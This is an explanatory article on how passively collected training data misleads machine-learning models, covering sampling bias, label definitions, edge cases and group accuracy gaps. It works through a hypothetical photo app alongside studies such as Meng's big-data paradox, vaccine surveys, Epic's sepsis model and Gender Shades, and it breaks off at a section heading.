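# How passively collected training data fails: unrepresentative samples, labels without a shared meaning, and rare cases

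## What passive data collection is and what a model learns from it

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than hand-written rules. To build a spam filter, engineers collect many messages, label each one as spam or not, and run a procedure that adjusts the model until its answers fit the labels. The labelled messages are the training data.

Passive data collection means gathering data that some activity happens to produce, without controlling who or what it includes. For example, people post photographs, rate films and tap buttons for their own reasons, and a company or researcher later collects the records. Active data collection means following a plan to draw examples from the target population, which is all the people, things and situations the model will have to work on.

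*No Free Delivery Service* (Nickel, 2024) describes the difference between active and passive collection in terms of probability. Any way of collecting data has a sampling distribution, which is how likely each case is to be collected. The target distribution is how often each case comes up where the model will be used. Active collection tries to sample from the target distribution, while passive collection uses whatever sampling distribution results from the activity that generates the data. That distribution may happen to match the target, but nothing in the collection process ensures that it does.

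The standard methods of active collection are simple random sampling and stratified sampling. Simple random sampling gives every member of the population the same chance of selection. Stratified sampling divides the population into groups and draws from each separately, so that no small group is left out by chance. O'Reilly's *Training Data*, a textbook chapter for engineers, contrasts these methods with convenience sampling, which takes whatever data is available, and notes that convenience still often drives the choice of training data.

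### Where passive data comes from

Scraped web text is the largest case of passive data collection. Common Crawl, a foundation that copies web pages and gives the archive away, released 2.2 billion pages in November 2026. A page is in the archive because someone published it and the crawler, a program that visits and saves pages, reached it. AI companies train models on such archives and other data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and more than a billion images for the company's model Claude Opus 5. The listed sources include Common Crawl, the company's own crawler, licensed collections, text and images that other models generated, and chats from users who allowed their use in training or sent feedback.

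Ratings are a second source. *Datasets*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, describes the roughly 100 million ratings used in a competition that Netflix opened in 2006. They came from 480,189 subscribers and covered 17,770 films. That makes about 8.5 billion possible pairs of subscriber and film, of which a little over 1% have a rating. Subscribers chose which films to rate, so the rated pairs are not a random sample. In services of this kind, as Nickel points out, a recommender system has usually narrowed the choice beforehand.

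App logs are a third example. *The Internet as Quantitative Social Science Platform* (2017) groups them with mobile-phone records and night-time satellite images, all by-products of delivering a service. Researchers then use the data for purposes the service was not designed for.

Passive collection is appealing partly because of its cost. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a paper on building a dataset of customer-service conversations, notes that scraping gathers vast amounts of user-written text quickly and cheaply, although labelling it may still cost money. The larger reason, on Nickel's account, is that the domains are too large for planned sampling. Nobody can list all the facts that a question-answering system might need and then sample from the list, so developers use the facts that people have published. Similarly, to get 100 million ratings by drawing at random from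 all pairs of subscribers and films, Netflix would have had to persuade each subscriber to watch about 200 randomly chosen films.

Planned collections tend to be small. *TEDI* (2025), a comparison of dataset documentation, associates direct collection, such as recording people in a laboratory, mostly with sets of up to 10 hours. TIMIT, a speech collection from the late 1980s that *Datasets* describes, contains about 5 hours of recordings from 630 speakers of eight American dialect regions, each reading ten sentences. Its makers chose the sentences and recorded the dialects, yet most of the speakers were employees of Texas Instruments, which helped to make the collection. A dataset can therefore be planned in one respect and chosen for convenience in another. A representative dataset resembles the target population in the features that matter for the task, so it makes little sense to call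 a dataset representative without naming those features.

### How a supervised model learns

Supervised learning is training on examples that come with answers. Google's introductory lesson *Supervised Learning* explains it with a rainfall forecast. Each example has features, which are the input values (temperature, humidity, cloud cover), and a label, which is the correct answer (inches of rain). For one example, the model predicts 1.15 inches, but the label is 0.75. The training procedure computes the gap, called the loss, and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the same features would give a prediction closer to 0.75. It repeats this for every example in the dataset, sometimes several times.

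This loop uses nothing outside the dataset, so it treats every label as the right answer. In its ordinary form, it also counts each example equally, so a kind of case with a thousand examples adjusts the model's numbers a thousand times as often as a kind with one. A dataset's size doesn't make up for a gap in coverage. An example in Google's lesson is a hundred years of weather records, all from July, which would be poor data for forecasting rain in January.

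Some labels come with the data. A subscriber who gives a film four stars has labelled it in passing, and so has someone who tags a photograph "sunset". O'Reilly calls these natural labels and takes recommendations as the standard case. A recommended item is labelled "good" if the user clicks on it and "bad" if they don't within, say, ten minutes. Text also comes with labels, because a language model first trains by predicting the next word, which the text already contains.

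Other labels come later, from people who look at each item and add them. ImageNet, a large collection of pictures that shaped research on image recognition, combined largely passive collection with planned labelling. According to *Datasets*, its makers took candidate photographs from image searches and the photo-sharing site Flickr. About 49,000 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then judged whether each picture showed what the search had named. Anyone who supplies labels, hired or not, is a rater (many papers say "annotator").

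*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) argues that labelling is a form of measurement. A measurement is meant to capture an idea, called the construct, such as happiness or the quality of a film. The label is only the mark that somebody made. To get from the construct to the label, someone has to define the construct, turn the definition into a procedure (a written instruction, a scale, a button) and apply that procedure to each item. Only then can anyone check the labels for reliability, which is whether labelling again would give the same result, and for validity, which is whether the labels measure the construct. With natural labels, often nobody defined a construct first. The button was there to run the service, and an engineer decided afterwards that pressing it meant "good".

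### The held-out test set and its assumption

A model can score well on its training examples by memorising them, so engineers set part of the collected data aside before training starts. This part is the held-out test set. After training they give the model the test inputs without the labels and compare its outputs with the labels. If the test set has $n$ examples with inputs $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, and $\ell$ measures how wrong a single output is, the test error of a model $f$ is the average

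$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

For a yes-or-no label, $\ell$ can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the test error is the share of wrong answers. We ultimately want to know the expected error, $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$, which is the average of $\ell$ over all the new cases that the same distribution could produce.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions for a model's average performance on test data to be a fair estimate of its expected performance on new data from the same distribution. The test data must not have been used to make the model, the test examples must be drawn independently from one distribution, and there must be enough of them for the average to be stable.

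The test error estimates the model's error on the distribution that the test examples came from. Anyone who uses it to predict how the model will do for its users assumes, often without saying so, that the users' inputs come from that distribution too. If they do, training data, test data and real inputs are all draws from one source, and testing on a random split of the collected data is enough.

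The history of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that was a standard exercise in the field for years, shows that the assumption can hold between a training set and a test set but remain uncertain for other data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had taken its training digits from two thousand Census Bureau employees and its test digits from five hundred high-school students, two different populations. *Datasets* recounts that the researchers who turned this material into MNIST mixed the two groups and split the mixture again, so the training and test sets each held digits from both employees and students. The new split could not show whether other people's handwriting resembles theirs.

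### A photo app, invented for illustration

The users of a hypothetical photo app have 10 million photographs in their albums, 1 million of which they have posted publicly. The company wants a feature that finds happy people and beautiful places in all 10 million. It builds its model from the public photographs because they are already available and nobody has to open a private album. Hired raters mark each person as happy or not happy and give each place a beauty score from 1 to 10. The engineers randomly set aside 100,000 of the public photographs as a test set and train the model on the other 900,000.

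The target population is all 10 million photographs. If the company had chosen its million at random, every photograph would have had a one-in-ten chance of entering the data. Instead, the chance depends on what people like to show. Suppose users have 300,000 photographs of beaches and post a third of them, and have 100,000 taken in hospitals and post one in a thousand. Beach photographs outnumber hospital photographs by 3 to 1 in the albums but by 1,000 to 1 in the training data. The company therefore has to check who and what is in the data before trusting the model.

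Whoever collects the labels also has to check whether the raters mean the same thing by them. One rater may mark every smile as happy, while another considers the eyes or the occasion. A 7 for beauty may be high praise from one person and indifference from another. Even careful raters are limited by what the photograph records. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (Ciston, 2025) gives the example of infrared cameras, which record the heat of a face but not the colour of its eyes. An ordinary camera records a smile but not the feeling behind it, so raters have to infer the feeling.

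Survey researchers have long asked who responds and whether the answers are correct. Eckman applies both questions to training data in *Collecting High Quality Training Data*, a course for people who build AI systems.

A third question, especially important in machine learning, is which cases are rare. Even a random sample would contain few of them. If 200 of the 10 million photographs show someone laughing behind a diving mask, a random tenth would contain about 20 of those, which is very little to learn from. The million public photographs might contain more, fewer or none.

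### Three senses of "edge case"

Engineers would call the laughing diver an edge case, or limit case. The term has at least three senses, and writers often switch between them.

"Edge case" can mean a case that is rare in the data. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, an essay on self-driving cars, Koopman includes anything that the training data under-represents or lacks, however common it is in the world. Heavy parkas are edge cases if the engineers collected their data in summer. So are familiar things in an unfamiliar combination. For example, a car should stop at a stop sign on a fixed post and then drive on, but if a road worker is holding the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it round.

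An edge case can also be an example at the border of a label's meaning. *Agile Deliberation* (2025), a paper on sorting images by subjective concepts, uses the term for images that help people see where a concept ends. For the photo app, a crying bride is one such case. Photos like this need not be rare, since albums are full of weddings, and even with a thousand more, the company would still have to decide whether "happy" applies to them.

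The remaining sense comes from engineering, where an edge case is an input with a value at or near the maximum or minimum. An example is a photograph so dark that almost every pixel is close to black. BSI's *Edge case* (2022), from the British standards body's vocabulary, gives a similar definition: a rare but plausible value of a single parameter. A combination of such values is a "corner case".

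A single photograph can fit all these descriptions, and some definitions merge them on purpose. *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), a study of labelling for self-driving systems, treats edge cases as scenarios that are rare or ambiguous and that raters find hard to label consistently. The difference still matters to the app's engineers because each problem needs a different fix. More photographs of divers would help the model with divers, but for the crying bride the engineers need a better definition of "happy", and the black photograph may only need a brightness check before it reaches the model.

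## How an unplanned sample misrepresents the world, and when that makes a model err

Personal choice fills the photo app's training data with beaches. Other causes can also make a sample differ from its target population, and several can affect the same dataset.

Some people and places hardly appear in passively collected data. Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, studied the origins of captioned pictures in three large web datasets that developers use to train image models. They sampled English captions that mention any of 20 everyday things, such as houses, roads and flags, and used a language model to identify the country each caption referred to. Of the captions that named a place, 48% referred to the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, 3.8% to Africa and 1.8% to South America. A country's share correlated strongly with the size of its economy (0.82,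 where 1 is a perfect correlation). More than half of the captions named no place, and their pictures could come from a different mix of countries.

Developers then discard part of what they have collected, and filtering on one property, such as language, can change the mix of another, such as geography. Basu and colleagues put South America's share of the Spanish captions in one of the same collections at 26.4%. A developer who keeps only English captions therefore loses many South American pictures without deciding to exclude the region.

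People also choose whether to post, rate or answer. Someone who had a wonderful or terrible meal has more reason to review the restaurant than someone whose meal was ordinary, so reviews over-represent strong opinions.

A system can also limit the data it later collects. A bank that uses a model to approve loans learns whether approved applicants repay, but not whether rejected applicants would have. If the photo app showed users a daily slideshow and recorded which pictures they liked, it would collect no reactions to the pictures it left out.

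### The error in an average

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for how far a skewed sample moves an average. Take a population of $N$ photographs. For each one, let $R$ be 1 if it entered the data and 0 if it didn't, and let $G$ be 1 if it shows a happy person and 0 if it doesn't. The recorded share of the population, $f$, is the average of $R$. The share of happy photographs in the data, $\bar{G}_n$, is the average of $R \times G$ divided by $f$. Subtracting the true share, $\bar{G}_N$, gives

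$$\bar{G}_n - \bar{G}_N = \frac{\overline{RG} - \bar{R}\,\bar{G}}{f} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R, G)}{f}.$$

The covariance on the right equals the correlation between $R$ and $G$, written $\rho$, times the standard deviation of each. The standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, so the error becomes

$$\bar{G}_n - \bar{G}_N = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $G$. The first factor describes how strongly entry into the data goes along with the value of interest, the second how much of the population is missing, and the third how much the value varies. The formula is pure algebra and holds for any sample, provided that the recorded values are correct.

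Suppose 40% of the app's 10 million photographs show happy people. The company has a tenth of the 10 million, so $f = 0.1$ and the middle factor is $\sqrt{0.9/0.1} = 3$. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no value with a 40% share is $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6} \approx 0.49$. If the correlation is 0.05, the error is $0.05 \times 3 \times 0.49 \approx 0.073$, and the company would estimate that 47% of the photographs show happy people. A small difference in behaviour is enough to produce this small correlation, with users posting 11.8% of their happy photographs and 8.8% of the rest.

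Meng also converts the error into an effective sample size, which is the number of randomly chosen cases that would typically give an error as large. A random sample of $m$ photographs, if $m$ is small compared with the population, has a typical error of $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. Setting this equal to the error above gives

$$m = \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2} = \frac{0.1}{0.9} \times \frac{1}{0.0025} \approx 44.$$

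The million public photographs give about as accurate an estimate of the share of happy photographs as 44 random ones would. An analyst who treated the public photographs as a random sample would report a margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points, but the estimate would be off by 7 points.

Even if users posted half of their photographs, the effective sample size would rise to only 400 if the correlation stayed at 0.05. Using a large survey from the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimates a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, are about as accurate as those from a random sample of 400.

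Simple random sampling works because it keeps the correlation tiny, typically about $1/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.0003 for 10 million photographs. When people choose for themselves what to post, nothing forces the correlation down as the population grows. If there were a billion photographs, with a tenth still posted and the correlation unchanged, the estimate would still be 7 points too high, but the reported margin of error would be ten times narrower. The larger sample would make people more confident in an equally biased estimate, which Meng calls the big data paradox.

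The correlation can't be calculated from the data alone, since every photograph in it has $R = 1$. Estimating it requires outside information about the missing photographs. The correlation also depends on the quantity being estimated. The same million photographs might give a poor estimate of happiness and a good one of how many pictures are in portrait format, if a picture's format doesn't affect whether users post it.

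### Three vaccine surveys

Outside information of this kind is rare, but it existed for COVID-19 vaccination in the United States, where the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled counts of the doses that states had given. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared those counts with three online surveys that asked adults whether they had received a first dose.

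| Survey | Responses | Whom it could reach | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 a week | active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 every two weeks | households with a known mobile number or email address | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 per round | a panel recruited from postal addresses, with internet access provided if needed | 4 points |

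Both large surveys overestimated vaccination. Delphi–Facebook's error would be between 14 and 20 percentage points even if the CDC's counts were off by 5%. That survey's effective sample size was below 10 in April 2021. The smallest survey had the widest margins of error, which contained the CDC figure in 10 of its 11 rounds.

Education explains part of the error. Bradley and colleagues report that in late March, people with no more than a high-school education made up 39% of US adults but 19% of Delphi–Facebook's respondents. The survey gave extra weight to under-represented ages and genders but not to education, so this group's weighted share was still only 21%. This affected the vaccination estimate because, according to the Household Pulse, 39% of people in the group had received a dose, compared with 67% of people with postgraduate degrees.

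The Household Pulse corrected for education and race but still overestimated vaccination by 14 percentage points. The people who answered were probably more likely to be vaccinated than people of the same education and race who didn't answer. Political allegiance may be one reason, because it is related to both vaccination and answering surveys.

Delphi–Facebook's makers intended it for comparing places and following changes over time, and advised caution about the levels themselves. However, its error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so it also got the change over time wrong. Its ranking of states by vaccination agreed only weakly with the CDC's in March (0.31 on a scale where 1 means the same order), but the agreement rose to 0.78 in May.

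### Why a wrong average need not mean wrong predictions

A survey estimates one number for a whole population, but the photo app has to label each photograph. Meng treats individual prediction as a separate and harder problem, and his formula doesn't give a model's error rate. A sample can give a badly wrong average and still be good enough to train a model that labels individual cases well.

If 70% of the app's 300,000 beach photographs and 20% of its 100,000 hospital photographs show happy people, then 57.5% of all 400,000 do. Among the posted photographs, the figure is about 70%, because almost all of them come from beaches. But if the posted photographs are typical of their kind, looking at beaches and hospitals separately gives the correct figures of about 70% and 20%.

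This situation is known as covariate shift. The mix of inputs differs between the training data and the target population, but the link from input to label is the same in both. With $X$ for the input, $Y$ for the label and $R = 1$ for cases that entered the data, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(Y \mid X, R{=}1) = P(Y \mid X) \times \frac{P(R{=}1 \mid X, Y)}{P(R{=}1 \mid X)}.$$

The left side is the link a model can learn from the data, and $P(Y \mid X)$ is the link in the population. If the chance of entering the data depends only on the input, the fraction equals 1 and the two links are the same.

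A flexible model, one that can fit different rules to different kinds of input, can then learn the right answer for each kind. As long as it has enough examples of every kind, their proportions hardly matter. This may well describe much of the photo app's data. Raters judge happiness from the photograph alone, so a photograph should get the same label whether or not the user posted it. The company could misestimate the share of happy photographs by 7 percentage points and still label most photographs correctly.

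But these conditions can fail. Some kinds of input may have too few examples, the link may differ between the data and the target population, or the model may not be flexible enough to fit every group.

### Kinds of input with few or no examples

Many rules can fit the training data equally well but disagree on cases it doesn't cover. If every happy face in the photo app's training data has a visible mouth, a rule based on the mouth and a rule based on the eyes may both give the right labels. Only the rule based on the eyes would work in a hospital ward where surgical masks hide people's mouths, but the model would have no examples that lead it to learn that rule over the other. Only 100 of the company's million photographs are from hospitals, and perhaps a handful of those show masks.

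Languages are the clearest large-scale example, because some have far more text online than others. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) had 22 models and model variants translate 200 English texts through a chain of four languages and back into English. Another language model compared the result with the original and deducted 1 point for each minor error, 5 for each major one and 25 for each critical one. A translation passed if it kept at least 80 of 100 points. The researchers used eight chains, grouped by how much training text they judged the languages to have.

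| Share of translations that passed (%) | Well-resourced languages | Medium | Chains with low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 97.0 | 94.7 | 59.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B (without extended reasoning) | 89.0 | 81.3 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (with extended reasoning) | 89.5 | 82.0 | 28.0 |
| GLM-5 (with extended reasoning) | 89.8 | 80.0 | 18.8 |

Scores for the medium group were fairly close to the best, but scores for the low-resource group were much lower. On the hardest chain, through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani, Gemini-3-Flash passed 40% of the time and GLM-5 passed 7%. Reasoning before answering helped DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, another open model, but could not make up for words it had never learned. It passed 7.2% of the low-resource translations with reasoning and 1.0% without.

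These figures exaggerate the gap for a single translation, because each text is translated five times and one bad translation can ruin it. If the translations succeed or fail independently, a 40% pass rate implies a success rate of about 83% per translation. That is still well below the more than 99% implied by the same model's 97% pass rate between well-resourced languages.

Exam-style tests show a smaller gap. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives results on a broad multiple-choice exam, professionally translated into other languages. The Claude model in the first column of its table has 96.7% for Hindi, 89.5% for Swahili and 78.9% for Yoruba. The weaker model in the last column has 80.1%, 64.7% and 46.1%, so its results also vary more between languages. Skorobogat and colleagues argue that such exams mostly measure knowledge and reasoning. When they sorted one model's errors on a test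 written in local languages, over 96% of its errors in Bengali came from not knowing a fact rather than misunderstanding the question. Models also did nearly all their reasoning in English. A good exam score in Yoruba is therefore weak evidence that a model can write good Yoruba.

A model may also lack knowledge about a place, whatever language the user writes in. *Afri-MCQA* (2026), a set of picture-based questions about African cultures, separates this problem from weakness in the language. Every model did worse on control tests in African languages than in English. But even when both tests were in English, open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, did considerably worse on African culture than on general knowledge. More Hausa or Yoruba text would help a model with the language but might not fill gaps in its knowledge of the culture.

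*IndicVisionBench* (2025) found something similar within India. Stronger models performed more evenly across cultural topics than weaker ones, and models did best when the questions were in English. Pictures of Odia culture, from the state of Odisha, were hard for all models, and Gemini 2.5 struggled with them in every language.

Some gaps don't follow a country's wealth. In *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday culture, vision-language models (models that take both pictures and text) averaged 74.4% on the United States, 70.6% on China, 63.7% on Mexico, 62.1% on Spain and 61.8% on Indonesia. Individual models differed in how their scores varied by country. On questions with pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 95.3% on China and 67.4% on Algeria, while PaliGemma2-10B, from Google, scored 61.7% on China and 64.0% on the United States.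 Differences in training data are a plausible reason, but the scores alone can't confirm it.

A model can also score low on pictures from a country for reasons unrelated to what it has learned about that country. *NormViz* (2026) compared 21 vision-language models on social norms in 16 countries. Molmo 2 8B scored 5.0% when given only the picture and 30.1% when also given a description of it in words. Much of the model's difficulty was therefore in reading the image.

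Even when a dataset has varied examples, a model trained on it can produce less varied ones. Basu and colleagues asked an early version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, trained on one of the datasets they studied, for pictures of the 20 everyday things in particular countries. The results looked fairly realistic, but the real pictures were on average 2.7 times as diverse. Generated cars in India tended to look old and dilapidated, although the dataset's pictures showed many kinds of Indian cars. Adding more pictures of Indian cars to the data would not necessarily have fixed this.

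### When the same input calls for a different answer

Covariate shift assumes that the same input should get the same label everywhere. Suppose the photo company wanted to know how people felt as well as how they looked. People might post a smiling photograph when they had enjoyed the day but keep an identical one private when they hadn't. A smile would then be better evidence of happiness in public photographs than in private ones. Training a more flexible model on more public photographs wouldn't correct the resulting errors on private ones.

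In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical-records software, released a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Stanford Magazine's *The Devil's in the Data* (2022), Epic trained it on 405,000 patient encounters at three healthcare organisations, and hundreds of hospitals then adopted it. University of Michigan researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and reported in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) that its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, below Epic's own range of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. At the alert threshold, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases.

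Part of the disagreement was about the label. Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical signs. One of the team said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own definition. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. An order partly reflects a doctor's suspicion, so its meaning depends on when doctors at each hospital usually prescribe.

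Results varied widely elsewhere too. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across outside evaluations. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Those are differences in patient mix, so the case combines several failures, and the evidence doesn't show how much each contributed.

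Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a more flexible model, and each hospital can adjust it using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new version had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and was better at every site. Because all four health systems had first adjusted the new version to their own patients, we can't tell from this study how much of the improvement came from local data and how much from the new design.

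The sites still differed after local adjustment. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to send alerts at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set the threshold at 37. At those thresholds, 13% to 26% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis, depending on the site.

The study's sample also had gaps. Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet. This removed between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, so the accuracy figures don't cover them. They also counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered both a culture (a laboratory test for infection) and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis every clinician missed would appear in the data as not having it.

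### When a model trades a small group's accuracy for a large group's

Even with the right labels and examples from every group, a model with limited flexibility may be unable to fit all the groups well. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, and a large group contributes most of that average, so the model tends to fit the large group at the expense of smaller ones.

Suppose 95% of the faces in the photo app's training data belong to one group and 5% to another, whose smiles look slightly different in the app's images. The model can learn one of two rules:

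| | Error, large group | Error, small group | Average, 95:5 mix | Average, equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 4% | 30% | 5.3% | 17% |
| Rule B | 6% | 10% | 6.2% | 8% |

Training on the 95:5 mix leads to rule A, because its average error is lower. Training on equal numbers from both groups, or giving the smaller group extra weight, leads to rule B. A more flexible model could learn a separate rule for each group, if it had enough examples of both, and so avoid trading accuracy on one group for accuracy on the other.

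The best-known evidence of a gap in error rates between groups is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and ran them through commercial programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that classify faces as male or female. The highest error rate among the three programs was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. The companies had not published their training data, so Buolamwini and Gebru could not trace the errors to it directly, but they found that about 80% or more of the people in two standard face datasets had lighter skin.

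All three companies then released new versions. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested them in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's program, which the first study had not covered, misclassified 31% of them. The large improvements within about a year show that the gap was not inherent to the task.

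Smaller differences have persisted. FHIBE, a 2025 image collection made with the consent of everyone pictured, lets researchers test programs that detect faces, match them or locate people's bodies. The article *FHIBE* reports that models tended to do better on younger people and people with lighter skin, though the pattern varied with the model and task.

Datasets of facial expressions, which would be the closest to the photo app's own data, are skewed too. Researchers at the University of Cambridge and Middle East Technical University studied RAF-DB, a collection of faces from the internet with labels such as "happy" and "angry", VentureBeat reported. In the part they examined, 77.4% of the people were white, 15.5% were Asian and 7.1% were African American. A model recognised the expressions of white men with 65.3% accuracy, of African American women with 61.6% and of Asian women with 59.1%.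 White men, who belonged to the largest group, had the highest score of the three, but a group's share of the data doesn't fully predict the model's accuracy on it. Asian women had the lowest score, even though the data included more than twice as many Asian people as African American people.

The same researchers tested a simpler task, telling smiling from non-smiling faces, on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Accuracy was 93.7% for younger women and 90.7% for older men, a difference that was not statistically significant. "Smiling" is an easier label than "happy" because it describes only the face, and a model may need fewer examples of each group to learn it.

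Skin disease is a harder test, because skin colour changes how a rash or a mole looks. Dermatologists often use the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types, from skin that burns easily (I) to skin that rarely does (VI). *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025) reports that SkinGPT-4, a model trained mainly on pictures of lighter skin, performed worse on darker skin. The researchers then trained versions of it further for particular diseases. The best version scored between 0.76 and 0.83 for types I to III and about 0.9 for types IV to VI on demographic parity, a fairness measure that runs up to 1. Demographic parity compares how often a model gives a diagnosis to each group, whether or not the diagnosis is right, so these scores don't prove that accuracy became equal.

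The scores of another dermatology model, *Skin-R1* (2025), did not fall steadily from lighter to darker skin. They were 0.53, 0.46, 0.55, 0.54, 0.49 and 0.48 for types I to VI. The two darkest types scored below average, as one would expect from a shortage of examples, but type II, a light skin type, scored lowest.

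## Checking who and what is missing from the data

Engineers can look for gaps like these before releasing a model. Every check requires them to decide which population the model is for and in what ways the data has to resemble it.

### What the data should resemble

The photo app's target could be the 10 million photographs now in users' albums, or the photographs they will take next year. The company also has to decide whether to count photographs or people. If it counts photographs, a user with 20,000 of them matters a hundred times as much as a user with 200.

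Sometimes the easiest way to fix a gap in the data is to narrow the product's intended use. The People + AI Guidebook, Google PAIR's design guide, describes a hypothetical app that identifies plants. Its makers train it mostly on North American plants because a labelled dataset already exists, and users then report errors in South America. The makers could have added South American plants to the data or released the app only in North America.

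The company then has to decide what it means by "representative". Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the word through more than a century of argument among statisticians and find no single meaning. At least three meanings matter for training data. The sample could match the albums' proportions, which in a planned sample of 10,000 photographs would mean 300 from beaches and 100 from hospitals. It could contain equal numbers from each group, with as many hospital photographs as beach ones. Or it could aim for coverage, which only requires enough photographs of every kind, perhaps at least 50 of each.

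Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, looked at how 140 papers introducing new datasets at two leading AI conferences in 2021 used the idea of representativity. Coverage appeared in 61% of the papers at one conference and 84% at the other, while matching proportions appeared in 14% and 31%, respectively. Twelve papers called their data representative without justification.

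The choice of sample affects the model. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard trained simple models to predict Californians' incomes from US census data, using samples of 31,306 people. One kind of sample matched the state's proportions by age, sex and race. The second kind over-sampled people with unusual combinations of characteristics. The proportional sample gave almost the same error as a training set five times its size. The second kind gave an error about 5% higher, but a measure of how much predictions differed between white and Native American people with the same income fell from 0.0017 to 0.0010. Native Americans were only 0.9% of the California data, so a proportional sample had little effect on how well the model fitted them.

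A company can therefore use a proportional sample to estimate its average error, but a training set may need a larger share of data from small groups. Google PAIR gives the example of a speech recognition system that should work equally well for everyone in the United States. Half of its training data might have to come from non-native English speakers, although they are a minority of the population.

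### Comparing the data with an outside source

The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that nobody can show that a sample represents a population without knowing how that population is distributed. The next step is therefore to find outside information about the target population, which for data about people is often a census.

Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, turn the comparison into a score. If group $i$ has share $p_i$ of the sample and $q_i$ of the population, the score is

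$$1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|.$$

A score of 1 means the shares match exactly. If a group makes up 5% of the data and 20% of the target, and everyone else is counted as one second group, the score is $1 - \frac{1}{2}(0.15 + 0.15) = 0.85$. To match the target, 15% of the sample would have to come from the first group instead of the second.

Hadfield and Konya scored how representative the samples were in seven rounds of a worldwide online survey about AI, with about 1,000 people in each round. The average score was 0.99 for gender, 0.83 for continent and 0.60 for country. For country, gender and age combined, it was 0.34. Part of that low score comes from the survey's size, since 1,000 people can't fill 2,699 combinations in the right proportions, but the best possible sample of 1,000 would still have scored about 0.79.

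A dataset can also match the population at a coarse level of detail but not at a finer one. *Time Profile of U.S. Neighborhoods* (2025) compared the number of mobile phones in a commercial location dataset with official population figures. The two agreed well for states and counties, but the phone counts were unreliable for individual neighbourhoods.

The census itself may not match the target population. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026), a paper on which people image generators should depict, uses a country's resident population as its reference but calls this a proxy, because residents can differ from citizens or from the intended audience.

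There is no census of photographs, but the app's company could draw 1,000 at random from all 10 million and ask the owners for permission to look at them. That would give the share of happy photographs to within about 3 percentage points, much closer than the estimate from the million public ones. If many owners refused, the sample would again include only photographs people were willing to show. Even if they all agreed, it would contain only about 10 hospital photographs, so the company could learn that hospitals were under-represented but not much about what those photographs look like.

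Inputs from a system's first users can also help show what the training data is missing, as long as those users resemble the later ones. They can reveal simple differences, such as blurry phone pictures where the training data had sharp ones. But one practitioner interviewed for *Designing Data* (Hopkins, Hohman and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that people who had problems with a product disliked using it, so the system had no record of them.

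### Searching for missing combinations

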